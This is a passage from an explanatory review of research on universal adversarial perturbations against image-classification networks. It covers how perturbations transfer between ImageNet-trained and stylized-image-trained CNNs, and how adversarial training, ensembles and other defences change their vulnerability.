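| Pattern computed on | Tested on ImageNet network | Tested on network trained on both | Tested on Stylized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9% | 25.4% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet network | 92.5% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
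| Network trained on both | 86.9% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Stylized network | 56.5% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

Each network misclassified about 92% of images when attacked with its own pattern. But the ImageNet network's pattern added less than nine percentage points to the Stylized network's error rate. Training on different images therefore changed which patterns fooled the network without making it less vulnerable to its own pattern.

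A fourth version was trained on both datasets and then on ImageNet alone. It again shared most of its vulnerability with the ordinary ImageNet network, whose pattern made this version misclassify 81.9% of images. The last stage of training strongly influenced which features the network relied on.

These results fit the feature account's prediction that networks relying on different features are vulnerable to different patterns. They don't rule out the geometric accounts, since learning new features also moves the boundaries and could rotate the shared directions. They count against the simpler idea that reliance on texture is the whole problem. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that ordinary ImageNet networks are biased towards texture at all. If it is right, the labels "texture-biased" and "shape-biased" poorly describe how the networks differ, although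 the weak transfer of perturbations between them shows that they do differ.

Adversarial training seems to change features in a similar way to training on stylised images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) finds that it makes networks more shape-biased, and *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) finds that it makes them less sensitive to texture and biased towards low frequencies. Training on stylised images also encourages reliance on shape but did not stop universal perturbations, so a preference for shape probably isn't what makes adversarially trained networks robust to them.

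Co and colleagues also combined their first three networks by averaging their class probabilities. The combination had 76.0% accuracy on clean images and at least 20.4% under every pattern tested, compared with about 8% for each network under its own pattern. However, the patterns had been computed for individual networks, so one optimised against the combination would probably reduce accuracy further. Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues later combined this approach with the Jacobian penalty in *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*.

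### Why the remaining patterns are easier to see

Universal perturbations for robustly trained networks are visible to people, partly because a pattern has to be larger to fool such a network. Their structure is more informative than their size. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, perturbations for the undefended network looked like high-frequency noise. After shared training with larger limits, they became more structured and even resembled objects. Some hid the original image so completely that a person could not have classified it. In the street-scene experiment, the perturbation contained recognisable parts of the target scene.

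Shafahi and colleagues appear to report the opposite, since the patterns computed for their hardened AlexNet had little structure. But they limited the perturbation size to 10, at which the attack largely failed. Mummadi and colleagues increased the size until 75% of images were misclassified. There is no reason to expect recognisable shapes from an optimisation that finds no effective pattern. When Shafahi and colleagues used a much larger limit for per-image attacks, the results did show clear features of other classes.

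The visible patterns suggest that robust training first removes the network's sensitivity to faint features and leaves it sensitive to stronger ones that people also use. A more distant or flatter decision boundary would explain why the patterns have to be larger, but not why they resemble objects. This resemblance is some of the better evidence for the feature account, although it is based on a few pictures judged by eye.

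On the ImageNet subset, a universal perturbation made the undefended network assign nearly all images to one dominant class, while the defended networks spread them over many more classes. Mummadi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating Jetley and colleagues' tests, which were used to link vulnerable directions with useful ones, on defended networks.

### Has anyone changed one cause at a time?

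None of these studies changed one suspected cause while holding the others fixed. Training on stylised images came closest in one respect, because it kept the architecture constant, but it did not control the shape of the decision boundaries. Universal adversarial training largely separated vulnerability to universal perturbations from closeness to a decision boundary, but it did not show which shared property it had removed.

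Sun and colleagues designed a more recent defence, Democratic Training, to counter the low entropy they found in the network's deep layers, where a few units dominate under a universal perturbation. The defence targets a specific step in how the perturbation changes the prediction. But this concentrated activity could be a consequence of the shared directions rather than their cause, so preventing it would not show why those directions exist.

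Adversarial training can change a network's margin, curvature, gradients and features together. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on per-image perturbations, the decision boundary moved further from the images and became flatter. The gradient also turned towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the average normalised inner product between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.90. Other adversarially trained networks have shifted towards shape and low frequencies.
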